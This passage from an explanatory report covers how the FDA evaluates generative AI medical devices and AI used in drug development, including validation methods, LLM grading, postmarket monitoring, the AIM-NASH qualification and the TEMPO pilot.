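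#### Five ways to confirm the results

Benchmarks may not show how a device performs in a clinic, so the FDA also wants some form of clinical confirmation. It lists five, in order of rising rigour and exposure of patients:

1. *Retrospective evaluation* runs the device on stored records of real patients, with artificial cases added where data are scarce.
2. *Shadow deployment* runs it during real care but hides its outputs from everyone treating the patient.
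3. *Standardised patient interactions* use trained actors who play patients.
4. *Clinician adjudication* has clinicians judge the device's work on real cases, sometimes without knowing its source.
5. *A prospective study* follows real patients as they or their clinicians use the device. It may be a randomised trial.

These methods suit some devices better than others. A stored scan is enough to test a model that drafts radiology reports, but a stored record often isn't enough to test a chatbot that interviews patients, because the chatbot may ask a question that the original doctor never asked. Shadow deployment has the same weakness, since nobody sees or answers the chatbot's questions. Actors can answer them, but they know their story and tell it more consistently than a frightened patient would.

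When a question has no single right answer, the paper also suggests comparing the device with either the consensus of a panel of clinicians or "a median clinician in practice". The choice could decide whether a device passes. Suppose five doctors each make the right decision in 80% of cases, and their errors are independent. A majority vote among them would be right in about 94% of cases, so a device that is right in 85% would do better than the median doctor but worse than the panel.

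The FDA says a prospective study "might not" be necessary in every case, and asks how large the other studies should be. Lenz finds the methods reasonable but not very new. Lenz thinks benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially the verification and validation that device makers already do, and that the new names may confuse them.

#### Can a language model mark the exam?

Doctors would need a long time to read ten thousand free-text answers, so companies would like another language model to grade them. The FDA does not rule this out. Its paper calls for graders who are independent of both the device maker and the developer of the underlying model, and says this independence "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM".

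Innolitics welcomes the idea, which it has promoted since 2024. In its scheme, experts mark perhaps 1,000 of 10,000 outputs and a language model marks the rest. Engineers and radiologists audit the model's marks and expect to accept more than 95% of them, while a second model provides another check.

The company should measure how many dangerous outputs the grader catches, rather than how often it agrees with the experts. If 100 of the 10,000 outputs are dangerous, a grader that passes everything agrees with the experts 99% of the time but catches none of the dangerous ones. The 1,000 outputs that the experts marked would contain only about ten dangerous ones. If the grader caught nine of those ten, its true catch rate could still be anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%. The company could improve the check by planting a few hundred known errors, as researchers did in the mammography experiment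 on automation bias. Even an independent grader may share the device's mistakes, because language models from different companies learn from much of the same text.

#### Less proof before sale, more checking afterwards

The FDA asks whether it should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative device in return for closer monitoring once the device is in use. This may be the most important question in the paper. The maker could repeat the benchmarks at intervals, have clinicians review a sample of real conversations and watch for drift in performance. The FDA also asks whether AI agents could do some of this work.

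Innolitics argues strongly for relying less on studies before sale and more on monitoring afterward. It argues that a study before sale tests one version on one group of patients, often months before launch, and can cost enough to bankrupt a small company. Monitoring continues for as long as the product is in use, catches failures that nobody predicted, and can be paid for out of sales. Innolitics sells regulatory and engineering services to the companies that would benefit, but its argument has some merit, especially for a product that will change often.

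But monitoring finds dangerous errors only after patients have received them. Suppose a company tests 300 conversations, finds nothing dangerous and launches an app that holds 100,000 conversations a month. The true rate of dangerous advice could still be close to 1%, or 1,000 conversations a month. If clinicians review a random 1% of conversations and recognise every dangerous one, an average of about 100 patients will receive dangerous advice before the reviewers see their first case. That would take about three days at a rate of 1% and ten months at a rate of one in 10,000.

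Accepting some errors in exchange for earlier access to a useful app looks more defensible when the errors have minor consequences, or when a clinician sees the output before anyone acts on it. Earlier access might justify a hundred bad suggestions about poison ivy, but it would not justify telling a hundred people with heart attacks to stay at home.

Past practice gives some reason to doubt that the FDA will make the trade. Lenz notes that the agency's guidance on premarket approval and De Novo requests already allows data collected after sale to settle some remaining questions about effectiveness, but that the agency has been reluctant to rely on such data. Lenz also thinks the monitoring proposals may require new legal authority.

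#### The supplier's model and AI agents

Device makers remain responsible for the whole product even if another company supplies the model inside it. The FDA asks how makers should detect changes to a supplier's model, and Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possibilities. A maker could require the supplier to keep a fixed version of the model available and give notice before withdrawing it. The maker could also rerun a standard test every night, though this would detect a change only if the test included questions that the change affected.

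To help reviewers, the paper proposes a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File". The model's developer would send the FDA confidential information about the model's architecture, training data sources and known failures in health care, along with commitments to announce updates. With the developer's permission, a device maker could then refer to the file without seeing its contents. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), filing would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to prove that its product was safe and effective.

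The FDA concedes that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" such information. Medical devices may be a tiny market for a company that sells a general model to millions of customers. The company might still file if several device makers made filing a condition of buying. Confidentiality would probably encourage filing, but hospitals then couldn't read the file.

The paper separately discusses agents, which are systems that plan and carry out several steps, often using other software. An agent might read a laboratory result, look up a guideline, calculate a dose and place an order. If each of ten steps goes right 99% of the time and errors are independent, the whole sequence goes right only about 90% of the time, so testing each step separately can make an agent look safer than it is. The FDA proposes no separate rules for agents and notes that some may not be devices. It asks whether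 agents need extra testing and oversight because they give people fewer chances to step in.

### What the comments argue about

The FDA had received more than 500 comments by the time RAPS published *GenAI*, which describes them as offering competing advice. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the commenters included patients, providers and device companies.

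In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports using the two axes to decide how much evidence a product needs, but doesn't want them to become an unofficial replacement for the legal risk classes. The Chamber's members include device manufacturers, foundation model developers and health systems. It asks for clear criteria and worked examples, since two companies might otherwise place similar products differently. It also warns against sharp boundaries on the grid, because a small change in how a company describes its product could then greatly change what it must prove, and companies would design products around the boundaries.

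The Chamber also objects to the word "competency", which it thinks implies that software has general competence like a person. It would rather test whether a device can do specified tasks, such as collecting a patient's history or recognising when to refer someone. Several of the FDA's ten elements are tasks of this kind, so the dispute is partly about words. But the wording could matter in advertising, because a company whose product had passed a "competency assessment" might present it as a qualified doctor.

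Another disagreement is over whether a product is riskier just because patients use it. The Chamber argues that the FDA should not assume so, and that an app that collects points to raise at the next appointment is much safer than one that tells people to change their medication now. The distinction is fair, but the first kind of app can still do harm if it reassures someone enough to cancel the appointment.

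*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these products, because the companies are best equipped to evaluate them. In a press release, the American Medical Association called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting innovation. The providers' argument is strongest for testing before sale, when only the company has access to the product. After sale, companies would still need the hospitals' diagnoses, even if they carried all of the responsibility.

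Some lawyers doubt that the FDA has authority over devices that can do a doctor's work. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* also mentions potential confusion among regulators. An FDA exam modelled on medical licensing comes close to regulating medical practice, which is the states' role. Some academics have gone further and proposed licensing AI itself as a clinician. The FDA would presumably answer that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices", and a product can still be a device even if it does something that used to require a doctor.

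### How good is the comparison with examining doctors?

Doctors' exam scores predict their patients' outcomes to some extent. In *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores With Patient Outcomes*, published in JAMA in 2024, Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues studied almost 7,000 newly trained hospital doctors in the United States. Seven-day mortality was 8% lower among patients of doctors in the top quarter of exam scores than among patients of those in the bottom quarter. Supervisors' ratings of the same doctors were not associated with mortality. The doctors weren't randomly assigned to patients, so the difference between the exam groups may partly reflect where high scorers choose to work.

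All of the doctors who took the exam had also finished years of supervised training, so it distinguished among people who had already shown they could talk to patients, notice when someone looked ill and ask for help. A language model can pass the same exam without having shown any of that. A person who answers hard questions about heart failure can be relied on to handle easier ones, but a model may answer the hard questions and then fail when a patient describes the same symptoms badly.

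*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* provides the clearest evidence that language models can perform well alone but poorly when people use them. Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people short descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some could consult one of three language models, while a control group used any source they liked. The models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when the researchers gave them the cases directly. People using the same models did so less than 35% of the time, and did no better than the control group at this or at choosing the right kind of care. Tests with simulated patients did not predict these failures.

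The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may be better at prompting users for missing information. The participants were also not really ill. Still, the earlier studies with clinicians show a similar gap. GPT-4 alone did much better on written cases than doctors using it, and the Kenyan tool gave mostly sound advice but did not clearly reduce treatment failures.

Benchmarks are better at ruling devices out than at showing that they help. No company should offer patients a device that fails to recognise a stroke on a written test. But a device that passes may still miss a stroke when a worried person with no medical training describes the symptoms, so if patients will use the device alone, the company also has to test it with people like that. The FDA's paper suggests this testing but does not present it as essential.

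One reason to set a higher pass mark for devices than for doctors is that a device that passes with a dangerous gap in knowledge could advise millions of patients, while a doctor with the same gap will treat perhaps a few thousand a year.

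## How does the FDA judge AI used to develop drugs?

A drug company doesn't need the FDA to authorise the AI it uses. The agency decides whether the drug is safe and effective, and if a model produced some of the evidence, reviewers have to decide whether to believe that evidence. Suppose a company tests a drug for liver disease and has AI software measure the scarring in each patient's biopsy. If the reviewers don't trust the measurements, they may reject the drug, however good it is. (Some models also meet the legal definition of a device, and then the device rules apply as well.)

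### Where AI enters a drug's life

The FDA's main document on AI used to develop drugs is its January 2025 draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*. It is mainly for sponsors, the companies or institutions responsible for a drug's trials and applications. It covers AI that produces information for a decision about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality.

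| Stage | What AI might do | Does the draft guidance cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Choose a protein to target, design a molecule | No |
| Toxicity testing | Predict harm, in place of some animal studies | Yes |
| Trial design | Predict how the body will handle a dose | Yes |
| Recruitment | Search hospital records for suitable patients | Only if it could affect safety or the results |
| Reading endpoints | Score biopsies or scans to see if the drug worked | Yes |
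| Manufacturing | Choose process settings, inspect vials | Yes |
| Safety reports after sale | Find and sort reports of side effects | Yes |
| Paperwork | Draft the application | Only if it could affect safety, quality or the results |

Whether a use belongs in the last row depends on what the software does. Using a language model to tidy the prose of a study report is administrative work. But a model that reads doctors' notes and fills in the report's table of side effects could change the results by missing an entry, so it should fall within the guidance. Similarly, if recruitment software suggests patients and a doctor then screens them in the usual way, an error mostly wastes time, but software that makes the final choice also determines whom the trial's results apply to.

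When companies use AI to handle reports of side effects after a drug goes on sale, they generally don't send the FDA their documents about the AI. They keep the documents on file and show them to inspectors who ask.

Sponsors already use AI often in drug development. In December 2025, RAPS's *Experts call on FDA to provide greater clarity* reported that the FDA's drug centre had received more than 800 submissions with AI. RAPS's *DIA*, a report from an industry conference in Philadelphia, gives a later figure of about 1,000. These figures aren't evidence that the AI works. One drug can generate many submissions, and the details are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many of the models mattered to a decision or how many the FDA rejected.

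### Have AI-discovered drugs done better in trials?

The FDA can leave drug discovery out of its guidance because a molecule designed by AI has to pass the same tests as any other. Phase 1 trials mainly test safety and dose in a small group of people, phase 2 trials test for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 trials are meant to confirm this in many more patients.

Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, counted molecules from AI-focused biotechnology companies up to the end of 2023. Of the 24 that had completed phase 1, 21 had succeeded, well above the industry's usual rate. Of the ten that had completed phase 2, four had succeeded, which is about average. This may mean that AI helps chemists design molecules that people tolerate but helps less in finding out what causes a disease. With only ten drugs, however, the true phase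 2 success rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. Showing reliably that AI had raised the rate from 30% to 40% would take about 350 drugs developed with AI and 350 developed without it.

Insilico Medicine's rentosertib is probably the best-known example. AI helped choose the protein it blocks and design the molecule. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, the lung disease that Fibresolve looks for. In a phase 2 trial of 71 patients in China, published in June 2025, the 18 patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 ml more air after 12 weeks, while the 17 on placebo could breathe out 20 ml less. The result is encouraging, but the confidence intervals for the two groups overlapped, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that patients live with for years.

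Insilico took about 18 months to get from a target to a candidate molecule, a stage that often takes several years. The phase 2 results came more than four years later. AI can shorten the search for a molecule, but it doesn't change how quickly patients' lungs deteriorate or recover, which a trial has to run long enough to measure.

### Seven steps to a credible model

For the uses it covers, the draft guidance has a seven-step framework for assessing a model's credibility. Credibility means trust, based on evidence, in the model's performance in a particular role. A model that is credible for choosing a dose is not necessarily credible for anything else. The FDA took the basic concepts from an engineering standard for physics-based models of medical devices.

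The FDA illustrates the first three steps with an imaginary Drug A, which can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose, although some turned out to be at low risk. The sponsor wants to use a model to identify the low-risk participants so they can go home.

1. The sponsor defines the question of interest, which here is who can safely go without monitoring in hospital.
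2. It defines the *context of use*, meaning the specific role and scope of the model in answering that question. This model's role is to sort participants into low and high risk from their baseline characteristics and laboratory values. Its scope is very wide, because nothing else determines who goes home.
3. It assesses the *model risk*, the possibility that the model's output leads to a wrong decision with a bad outcome. Model risk combines *model influence* (how much the model counts compared with other evidence) and *decision consequence* (how serious a wrong decision would be). Both are high for Drug A, so the model risk is high.
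4. It writes a plan for establishing that the model is credible in this context of use.
5. It carries out the plan, preferably after discussing it with the FDA.
6. It reports the results and any departures from the plan.
7. The sponsor and the FDA consider whether the model is good enough. If either thinks it isn't, the sponsor can bring in other evidence, test the model more rigorously, train it on more data, add safeguards, try another kind of model, or narrow or abandon the context of use.

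Step 4 takes the most work. The sponsor describes the model's inputs, outputs and structure, where the training data came from, who labelled the data, and how it kept the test data separate, for example by using a different trial or health system. It also reports accuracy with confidence intervals. If a person will check the model's output, the sponsor should test the person and the model together, which seems wise given the experiments on automation bias. The FDA may ask for very little of this for a low-risk model, but all of it and more for a high-risk one. It also expects high-risk models to meet stricter performance standards.

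### Changing one factor

In the FDA's second example, a drug manufacturer uses AI to check images of every vial of an injectable Drug B for the right fill level. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the decision consequence is high. But the company also measures the volume in a sample of vials from every batch, which makes the model's influence low and the model risk medium.

The table below applies the same reasoning to variations on Drug A. The ratings in the first and last rows are the FDA's own, and the middle two are what its method seems to imply.

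| Case | Model influence | Decision consequence | Model risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A, and the model alone decides who goes home | High | High | High |
| Drug A, and participants must also pass a blood test | Lower | High | Probably medium |
| Drug A, if the reaction were only a mild rash | High | Low | Probably medium |
| Drug B, with a sample from each batch measured | Low | High | Medium |

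The draft doesn't give numbers for how much evidence each level requires, but a rough calculation shows why the blood test matters. Suppose the sponsor of Drug A wants to be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 people sent home will have the reaction. If the sponsor relies on the model alone, it needs records of about 3,000 past participants whom the model would have labelled low-risk, with no reactions among them. Few drugs have been given to that many people at this stage.

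Now suppose everyone also has a blood test six hours after the dose, and the test catches four out of five developing reactions. The model can then be wrong five times as often for the same overall risk, so about 600 past participants would be enough. This assumes the test catches the reactions the model misses as reliably as it catches the others, which the sponsor would have to check. The reaction is as dangerous as before and the model hasn't changed, but the sponsor no longer relies on the model alone, which could decide whether the plan is feasible.

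### Is the guidance final?

The guidance was still a draft in late October 2026. The FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents*, a list of the year's new drug guidances, includes no final version up to 20 October. In April the agency still called the document a draft but promised to apply its considerations anyway. The list includes a final international guidance on "model-informed drug development", dated June 2026, but that covers mathematical models in general.

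A sponsor planning a trial now may therefore have to guess what reviewers will want in two or three years, when the results are in.

### AIM-NASH, a tool that any sponsor can use

A sponsor normally has to justify its model in each drug programme. Alternatively, the FDA can accept a tool for a stated context of use, which is called *qualification*. Any drug development programme can then use the tool in that context, according to Reuters. The FDA qualified its first AI tool, AIM-NASH, on 8 December 2025.

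AIM-NASH helps pathologists score liver biopsies in trials of drugs for MASH (metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis, formerly called NASH), a disease in which fat builds up in the liver and leads to inflammation and scarring. A pathologist gives each biopsy four scores: fat from 0 to 3, inflammation from 0 to 3, "ballooning" (swollen, damaged cells) from 0 to 2, and scarring from 0 to 4. The scores determine who can enter a trial and often whether the drug has worked. The FDA can grant an early form of approval based on improved scores, before anyone knows whether patients live longer.

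Expert pathologists often disagree about the scores, which can hide a drug's effect. Say the disease really clears up in 30% of patients on a drug and 10% on placebo, but the reader misjudges one in five patients, both among those whose disease cleared up and among those whose disease didn't. The trial will show about 38% against 26%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 12. The company would need about 230 patients per group to detect it reliably. If the reader misjudged only one in ten, about 115 per group would be enough.

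The tool works in two stages, according to the *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) from the EMA, the European Union's drug regulator. One set of neural networks marks where fat, inflammation, ballooning and scarring appear on the image. A second set, trained on scores from ten expert liver pathologists, turns the pattern into scores. A pathologist then looks at the slide and accepts or rejects each score.

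#### How the maker tested it

PathAI, which makes AIM-NASH, tested it on more than 1,400 biopsies from four completed trials, with about 13,000 separate readings. Pulaski, Harrison and colleagues' *Analytical and Clinical Validation of AIM-NASH* compared three kinds of reading with the consensus of an expert panel: the software alone, a pathologist using the software, and a pathologist without it. Many of the researchers worked for PathAI.

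They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. The table shows how much higher the agreement was than for a pathologist working without the software.

| Feature | Software alone | Pathologist with software (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Fat | +0.01 | +0.01 (−0.02 to 0.04) |
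| Inflammation | +0.12 | +0.12 (0.08 to 0.17) |
| Ballooning | +0.15 | +0.15 (0.11 to 0.19) |
| Scarring | −0.01 | +0.01 (−0.02 to 0.03) |

The software helped pathologists score inflammation and ballooning, on which they disagree most, and made no clear difference to the other two. Agreement with the panel on whether a patient's disease had cleared up, which can decide a trial, rose from 0.37 to 0.54, still far from perfect. The peer-reviewed version, *Clinical validation of an AI-based pathology tool* (2024), reaches the same conclusions. The FDA (2025) was more reserved when it announced the qualification, describing the assisted readings as "similar" to those of individual pathologists.

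The two columns of the table are almost identical, so the pathologists' review, which both regulators stress as a safeguard, made hardly any difference to average accuracy. Perhaps the pathologists accepted nearly every score, or perhaps their good and bad corrections cancelled out. They also have to check that the sample is usable and look for anything the software wasn't built to find, but the table doesn't measure that.

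Many MASH trials use a panel of pathologists, so Pulaski and colleagues also compared one assisted pathologist with a second panel. The assisted pathologist agreed with the expert consensus about as well as the second panel did on inflammation (0.43 against 0.44) and ballooning (0.56 against 0.53), but less well on fat (0.68 against 0.75) and scarring (0.65 against 0.72). All four results were within the study's non-inferiority margin. A sponsor that replaces its panel with one pathologist and the software would save experts' time, but shouldn't expect better scores for scarring.

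The tool missed one of its targets, which was to show more than 85% agreement between its scores when different laboratories scanned the same slides. Across three laboratories, its scores for fat, inflammation and scarring matched 85% to 87% of the time, but the confidence intervals extended as low as 80%. Pairs of pathologists agreed even less often. Still, a trial that sends slides to several laboratories will get some differences in scores that have nothing to do with the patients. The EMA accepts the tool only with one model of scanner.

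All of these tests use the expert panel as the standard for correctness, although the tool was built because experts disagree. An earlier study, *AI-based automation of enrollment criteria and endpoint assessment in clinical trials*, provides a more independent check. It found that finer-grained scores from the software predicted how long patients with advanced scarring would go without their disease getting worse.

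#### What qualification permits

A sponsor can use AIM-NASH in a MASH trial without justifying the tool from the beginning. The sponsor must still show that the drug works, and PathAI states that the tool is not for diagnosing patients. The EMA lets sponsors use it in phase 2 and phase 3 trials to select patients and measure results, with a single central pathologist reviewing the scores.

The European qualification covers only the locked version of the tool. A major change, such as adding a lot of new training data, might require a new qualification. Even minor changes have to be documented in the application for each drug whose trials used the tool, because the EMA has no procedure for amending a qualification. Device makers, by contrast, have change control plans for handling changes.

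Qualification is also slow. PathAI first met the FDA about the tool in January 2020, so the process took almost six years. The EMA adopted its opinion in February 2025, more than nine months before the FDA's decision. Few AI companies would want to keep a model unchanged for almost six years. A sponsor that needs a model for a single trial would do better to justify it to the FDA within that drug's own programme.

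### Ten principles and a pilot

The FDA and the EMA issued ten joint principles for AI in drug development on 14 January 2026. They are general and closely resemble the draft guidance. Under them, sponsors should define a clear context of use, test in proportion to risk, document their data and maintain the model throughout its life. McMullen (2026), who directs the FDA's China office, described them as a foundation for good practice and a guide to where regulators could work together. The principles don't specify how much evidence is enough. Their main value is probably that a company running one trial for both markets can expect the two agencies to ask similar questions, as they did for AIM-NASH.

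In April 2026 the FDA proposed a pilot programme for AI in early trials. According to the FDA's *AI-Enabled Optimization of Early-Phase Clinical Trials Pilot Program* (2026), companies running such trials would use AI to recruit patients, choose doses, watch for side effects and decide sooner whether to continue. The office of the FDA commissioner would coordinate the pilot.

In most of the notice, the FDA asked questions about which trials to include, how long the pilot should last, what to compare the results with, how to detect drift in a model, and how to measure whether decisions had improved. RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials* reported that companies and academics wanted clearer objectives, a governance structure with specific metrics, and more alignment with other regulators.

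These criticisms seem right, although a request for information is the proper time to ask basic questions. The FDA suggests measuring, among other things, whether better early decisions reduce late-stage failures. A drug that enters phase 1 this year may not finish phase 3 until the 2030s, and as with AI-discovered drugs, detecting a realistic improvement would take hundreds of them. A pilot could more easily measure how often the model and the sponsor's usual method choose the same dose, or how long trials take to recruit patients, although faster recruitment has little value if the trial enrols the wrong people.

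The pilot has also lost some of its likely supporters. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported in July that Commissioner Makary and the agency's chief AI officer had both left. The acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, said AI was still a top priority.

### Animal tests and factories

The FDA also wants models to replace some animal tests. RAPS's *Makary, Prasad lay out priorities for FDA* describes a 2025 roadmap that relies on AI models of toxicity and "organs-on-a-chip", small devices containing living human cells. The agency followed it with draft guidance on such alternatives in March 2026.

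Under the credibility framework, a toxicity model that replaces an animal study would often be high-risk, since it would help decide whether to give a new substance to people for the first time. A sponsor could lower the model's influence by combining it with tests on human cells and a very low first dose. Good test data is harder to find, because companies rarely give people substances that looked poisonous in animals, so there are few human results to check a model's warnings against. A model trained on animal results can at best predict what an animal study would have found, so it would spare animals but wouldn't predict the effects on people any better than the study would.

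AI in a drug factory raises a different problem because it keeps running for years after the FDA approves the drug. In the 2025 draft, the FDA asks manufacturers to monitor a model's accuracy, decide in advance what would trigger a new test, and put changes through the factory's ordinary quality system. Manufacturers can also agree with the FDA beforehand on changes that won't need a submission, much as device makers do in a change control plan.

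The FDA's drug centre planned to add to this in 2026 with a guidance on assuring the quality of AI-based software in manufacturing and clinical investigations, according to RAPS's *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions and more*. The guidance had not appeared on the list of new guidances by 20 October.

*A former AI regulator, now in industry* (Trang, 2026) gives an example of why companies want it. Tala Fakhouri, who worked on the 2025 draft at the FDA, described a large drug company that wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude to translate code between programming languages. Because of FDA guidance from 2002, the company tried to validate Claude like conventional software, a process that used to involve a screenshot of every click. Fakhouri called this "insane", because a generative model may give a different answer each time. The company could reasonably have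 tested the translated code instead. The FDA's device centre has moved to a more flexible, risk-based approach to software, but its drug and biologics centres have not.

### How much evidence is enough?

The most common complaint about the framework is that it is vague. The FDA doesn't define where medium risk ends and high risk begins, so two companies or two reviewers could rate the same model differently. The FDA's two worked examples stop at step 3, so they don't show sponsors what to do next.

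Fakhouri told Trang that the guidance was deliberately vague so that sponsors could choose their own methods. She is now an executive at Parexel, which runs trials for drug companies and advises them on AI, and she sees her clients reading the guidance as strictly as possible because they fear inspections. They check every piece of data, even patients' home addresses, as if the trial depended on it. She also blames the FDA. Some of its divisions are more cautious than others, inspectors don't always follow the policies that reviewers apply, and job cuts in 2025 eliminated an office that helped explain new guidance to staff.

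Publishing worked examples, as Fakhouri recommends, looks like a better remedy than a rigid table of requirements, which would suit few models because a fill-level camera and a toxicity predictor have little in common. Device makers can read a public summary, however thin, of how a competitor tested its software, and can use that device as a predicate. Drug sponsors mostly can't see what the FDA has accepted, because the applications are confidential. The agency could describe a few dozen of the roughly 1,000 submissions it has received without naming the drug or the company.

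### Models that a sponsor can't see inside

If a sponsor uses a pre-trained model, the FDA asks the sponsor to identify the data the model was trained on and explain how it was developed. Sponsors that build on a commercial language model usually can't answer, because the supplier keeps this information secret. The agency asks for less information about low-risk models, so the problem mostly arises where an error would matter. In its notice about the pilot, the FDA asked whether any transparency measures would work for both proprietary models and models that sponsors develop themselves.

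Sponsors can still test a closed model on their own data, and for many purposes a good test is more informative than a description of the training. But the test can mislead if the model was trained on the answers. If a sponsor tests whether a language model can find side effects in the records of an old trial, the trial's published results may have been in the training data, and only the supplier can rule this out. The confidential file on foundation models that the FDA has suggested for devices would help here too, if suppliers agreed to provide one.

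### When the model changes during a trial

The 2025 draft has little on models that change during a trial. The FDA notes that it typically assesses AI evidence produced at one point in time, and its advice on updating models is mainly about those used in drug manufacturing.

Suppose software scores each patient's liver scarring at the start and end of a year-long trial, and 35% of patients on the drug and 20% on placebo actually improve. Halfway through, the supplier releases a new version that scores slightly lower, so one in ten of the patients who haven't improved appears to have improved. The trial will show improvement in about 42% of patients on the drug and 28% on placebo. The difference between the groups is almost unchanged because the update affected both. Without a placebo group, there would be no comparison to offset the error, and the trial's result would be 42% instead of 35%.

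A sponsor using AI on stored images can keep the old version until the trial ends or run every slide through the new one. Drug A's sponsor can't redo earlier decisions this way, because its model decides on the day whether participants go home, and those wrongly sent home can't be readmitted retroactively. The sponsor could test a new version on participants from the earlier trials, all of whom stayed in hospital, and switch only if it passes. If another company owns the model, the sponsor also needs a contract that keeps the old version running until then.

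## How does the government speed medical AI to patients, and where has the FDA refused?

To reach patients, a medical AI product usually needs the FDA's permission and someone willing to pay for it. Federal programmes help developers with both, and in January 2026 the FDA stopped enforcing device rules for more decision-support software and wearables. Three months later it refused a request from the radiology company Harrison.ai to let established makers sell new products without a 510(k).

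### Breakthrough designation and early meetings

Breakthrough designation is for devices that address serious conditions and could meaningfully improve on existing care. A company that receives it can talk to the FDA's reviewers earlier and more often, but it still has to meet the full requirements for safety and effectiveness. The FDA can grant the designation before the main trial is finished, so the designation isn't evidence that a device works.

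In March 2026 the start-up RecovryAI announced a designation for a generative AI assistant that surgeons would prescribe to patients going home after a hip or knee replacement. Patients describe their recovery, and the software either gives advice or alerts the care team. RecovryAI plans to apply through the De Novo route.

Companies without the designation can also ask for early meetings. RecovryAI began its meetings in 2024 and used them to refine its main endpoint, its sample size and how doctors would judge the software. Such meetings may save more time than a faster review, because a company that designs its study badly may have to run it again.

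The patient phase of the study has finished. RecovryAI reports that 525 patients had more than 43,200 conversations with the software, and that three physicians are independently reviewing each conversation. The main measure is how often the software agrees with them. The number of patients who had complications matters more than the number of conversations. If 2% had a serious complication, that would be about ten people, and even if the software caught all ten, its true catch rate could be as low as about 70%. The company is also testing about 1,500 artificial conversations about rare and complicated cases, which should help, although it generated them with its own system.

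It is hard to tell how much time the designation saves. RecovryAI will have spent about two years talking to the FDA before it applies. Comparing review times for designated and ordinary devices would not show this, because designated devices tend to be newer and harder to assess.

### The TEMPO pilot and Medicare

ArentFox Schiff's *Staying on TEMPO* describes a "chicken-and-egg" problem in digital health. Companies struggle to get authorisation and payment without results from real patients, but hospitals and insurers are reluctant to use a product that lacks authorisation and payment. The FDA and Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, are trying to solve this with two linked schemes.

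Medicare's ten-year ACCESS programme pays digital health companies for patients' outcomes instead of for each service (Landi 2026, *CMS extends ACCESS model to more chronic conditions*). The first participants started in July 2026, and Medicare extended the programme to more conditions in September.

The FDA's TEMPO pilot lets selected companies supply unauthorised devices to patients in ACCESS. FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot Frequently Asked Questions* requires that the manufacturer be based in the United States, that a clinician supervise the treatment, and that the device not pose a potential for serious risk. The FDA expects to choose up to about ten companies in each of four areas: early heart, kidney and metabolic conditions; more advanced ones such as diabetes; chronic musculoskeletal pain; and depression or anxiety.

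In return, companies collect data on how patients do, report to the FDA (perhaps every six months) and eventually apply for authorisation. The FDA may also agree not to enforce its rules on informed consent and ethics boards. But according to Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2*, ACCESS participants that use a pilot device must get enhanced consent from patients.

The FDA announced the first participant, the glucose monitor company Dexcom, on 22 July 2026. Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot* lists three more that had joined by 21 August. Cadence has a tool that helps clinicians adjust blood pressure drugs, and SonderMind has an app for depression and anxiety. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* describes the third company's product, an AI voice agent that phones patients and delivers 20-minute sessions of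 cognitive behavioural therapy with clinician oversight.

It is debatable whether AI therapy for significant depression fits a pilot that excludes serious risks. MedTech Dive reports that SonderMind's app is not for people with suicidal thoughts, mania, psychosis or post-traumatic stress disorder. Its safety therefore depends partly on someone identifying those patients first. The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated whether the devices are effective for their uses in the pilot.

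The pilot may not settle that question. The FDA asks companies to propose performance goals and a statistical plan, but it doesn't list a comparison group as something they should include. People often join a blood pressure programme after an unusually high reading, and their next reading is usually lower whatever they do. If 60 of 100 patients reach their target but 40 would have reached it anyway, the device helped 20 people, but the company would count 60 successes. ACCESS should also include patients who don't use a pilot device, and Medicare could compare the two groups if they were similar enough.

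### Payment codes

Most American doctors bill insurers with codes maintained by the American Medical Association. To get a permanent code, a procedure must use devices that have FDA clearance or approval wherever the law requires it. The criteria also include widespread use and published clinical evidence, according to the American College of Radiology (ACR, 2026). A new AI product therefore has to be widely used before it can get the permanent code that would make it easier to pay for. Medicare makes temporary extra payments to hospitals that use certain new technologies, and one of Harrison.ai's products has qualified.

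ACR also points out that radiology practices receive no dedicated payment for testing AI software on their own patients or monitoring it afterwards. Large hospitals may be able to cover this cost, but small practices mostly have to trust the manufacturer.

### Elsa and the people who use it

The FDA also uses AI to do its own work faster. In June 2025 it gave staff Elsa, a large language model assistant that summarises reports of side effects, compares drug labels and writes code. In December it added agentic tools for longer tasks such as premarket reviews. The agency said at the time that more than 70% of its staff had used Elsa voluntarily, but that figure doesn't show whether reviews became faster or better.

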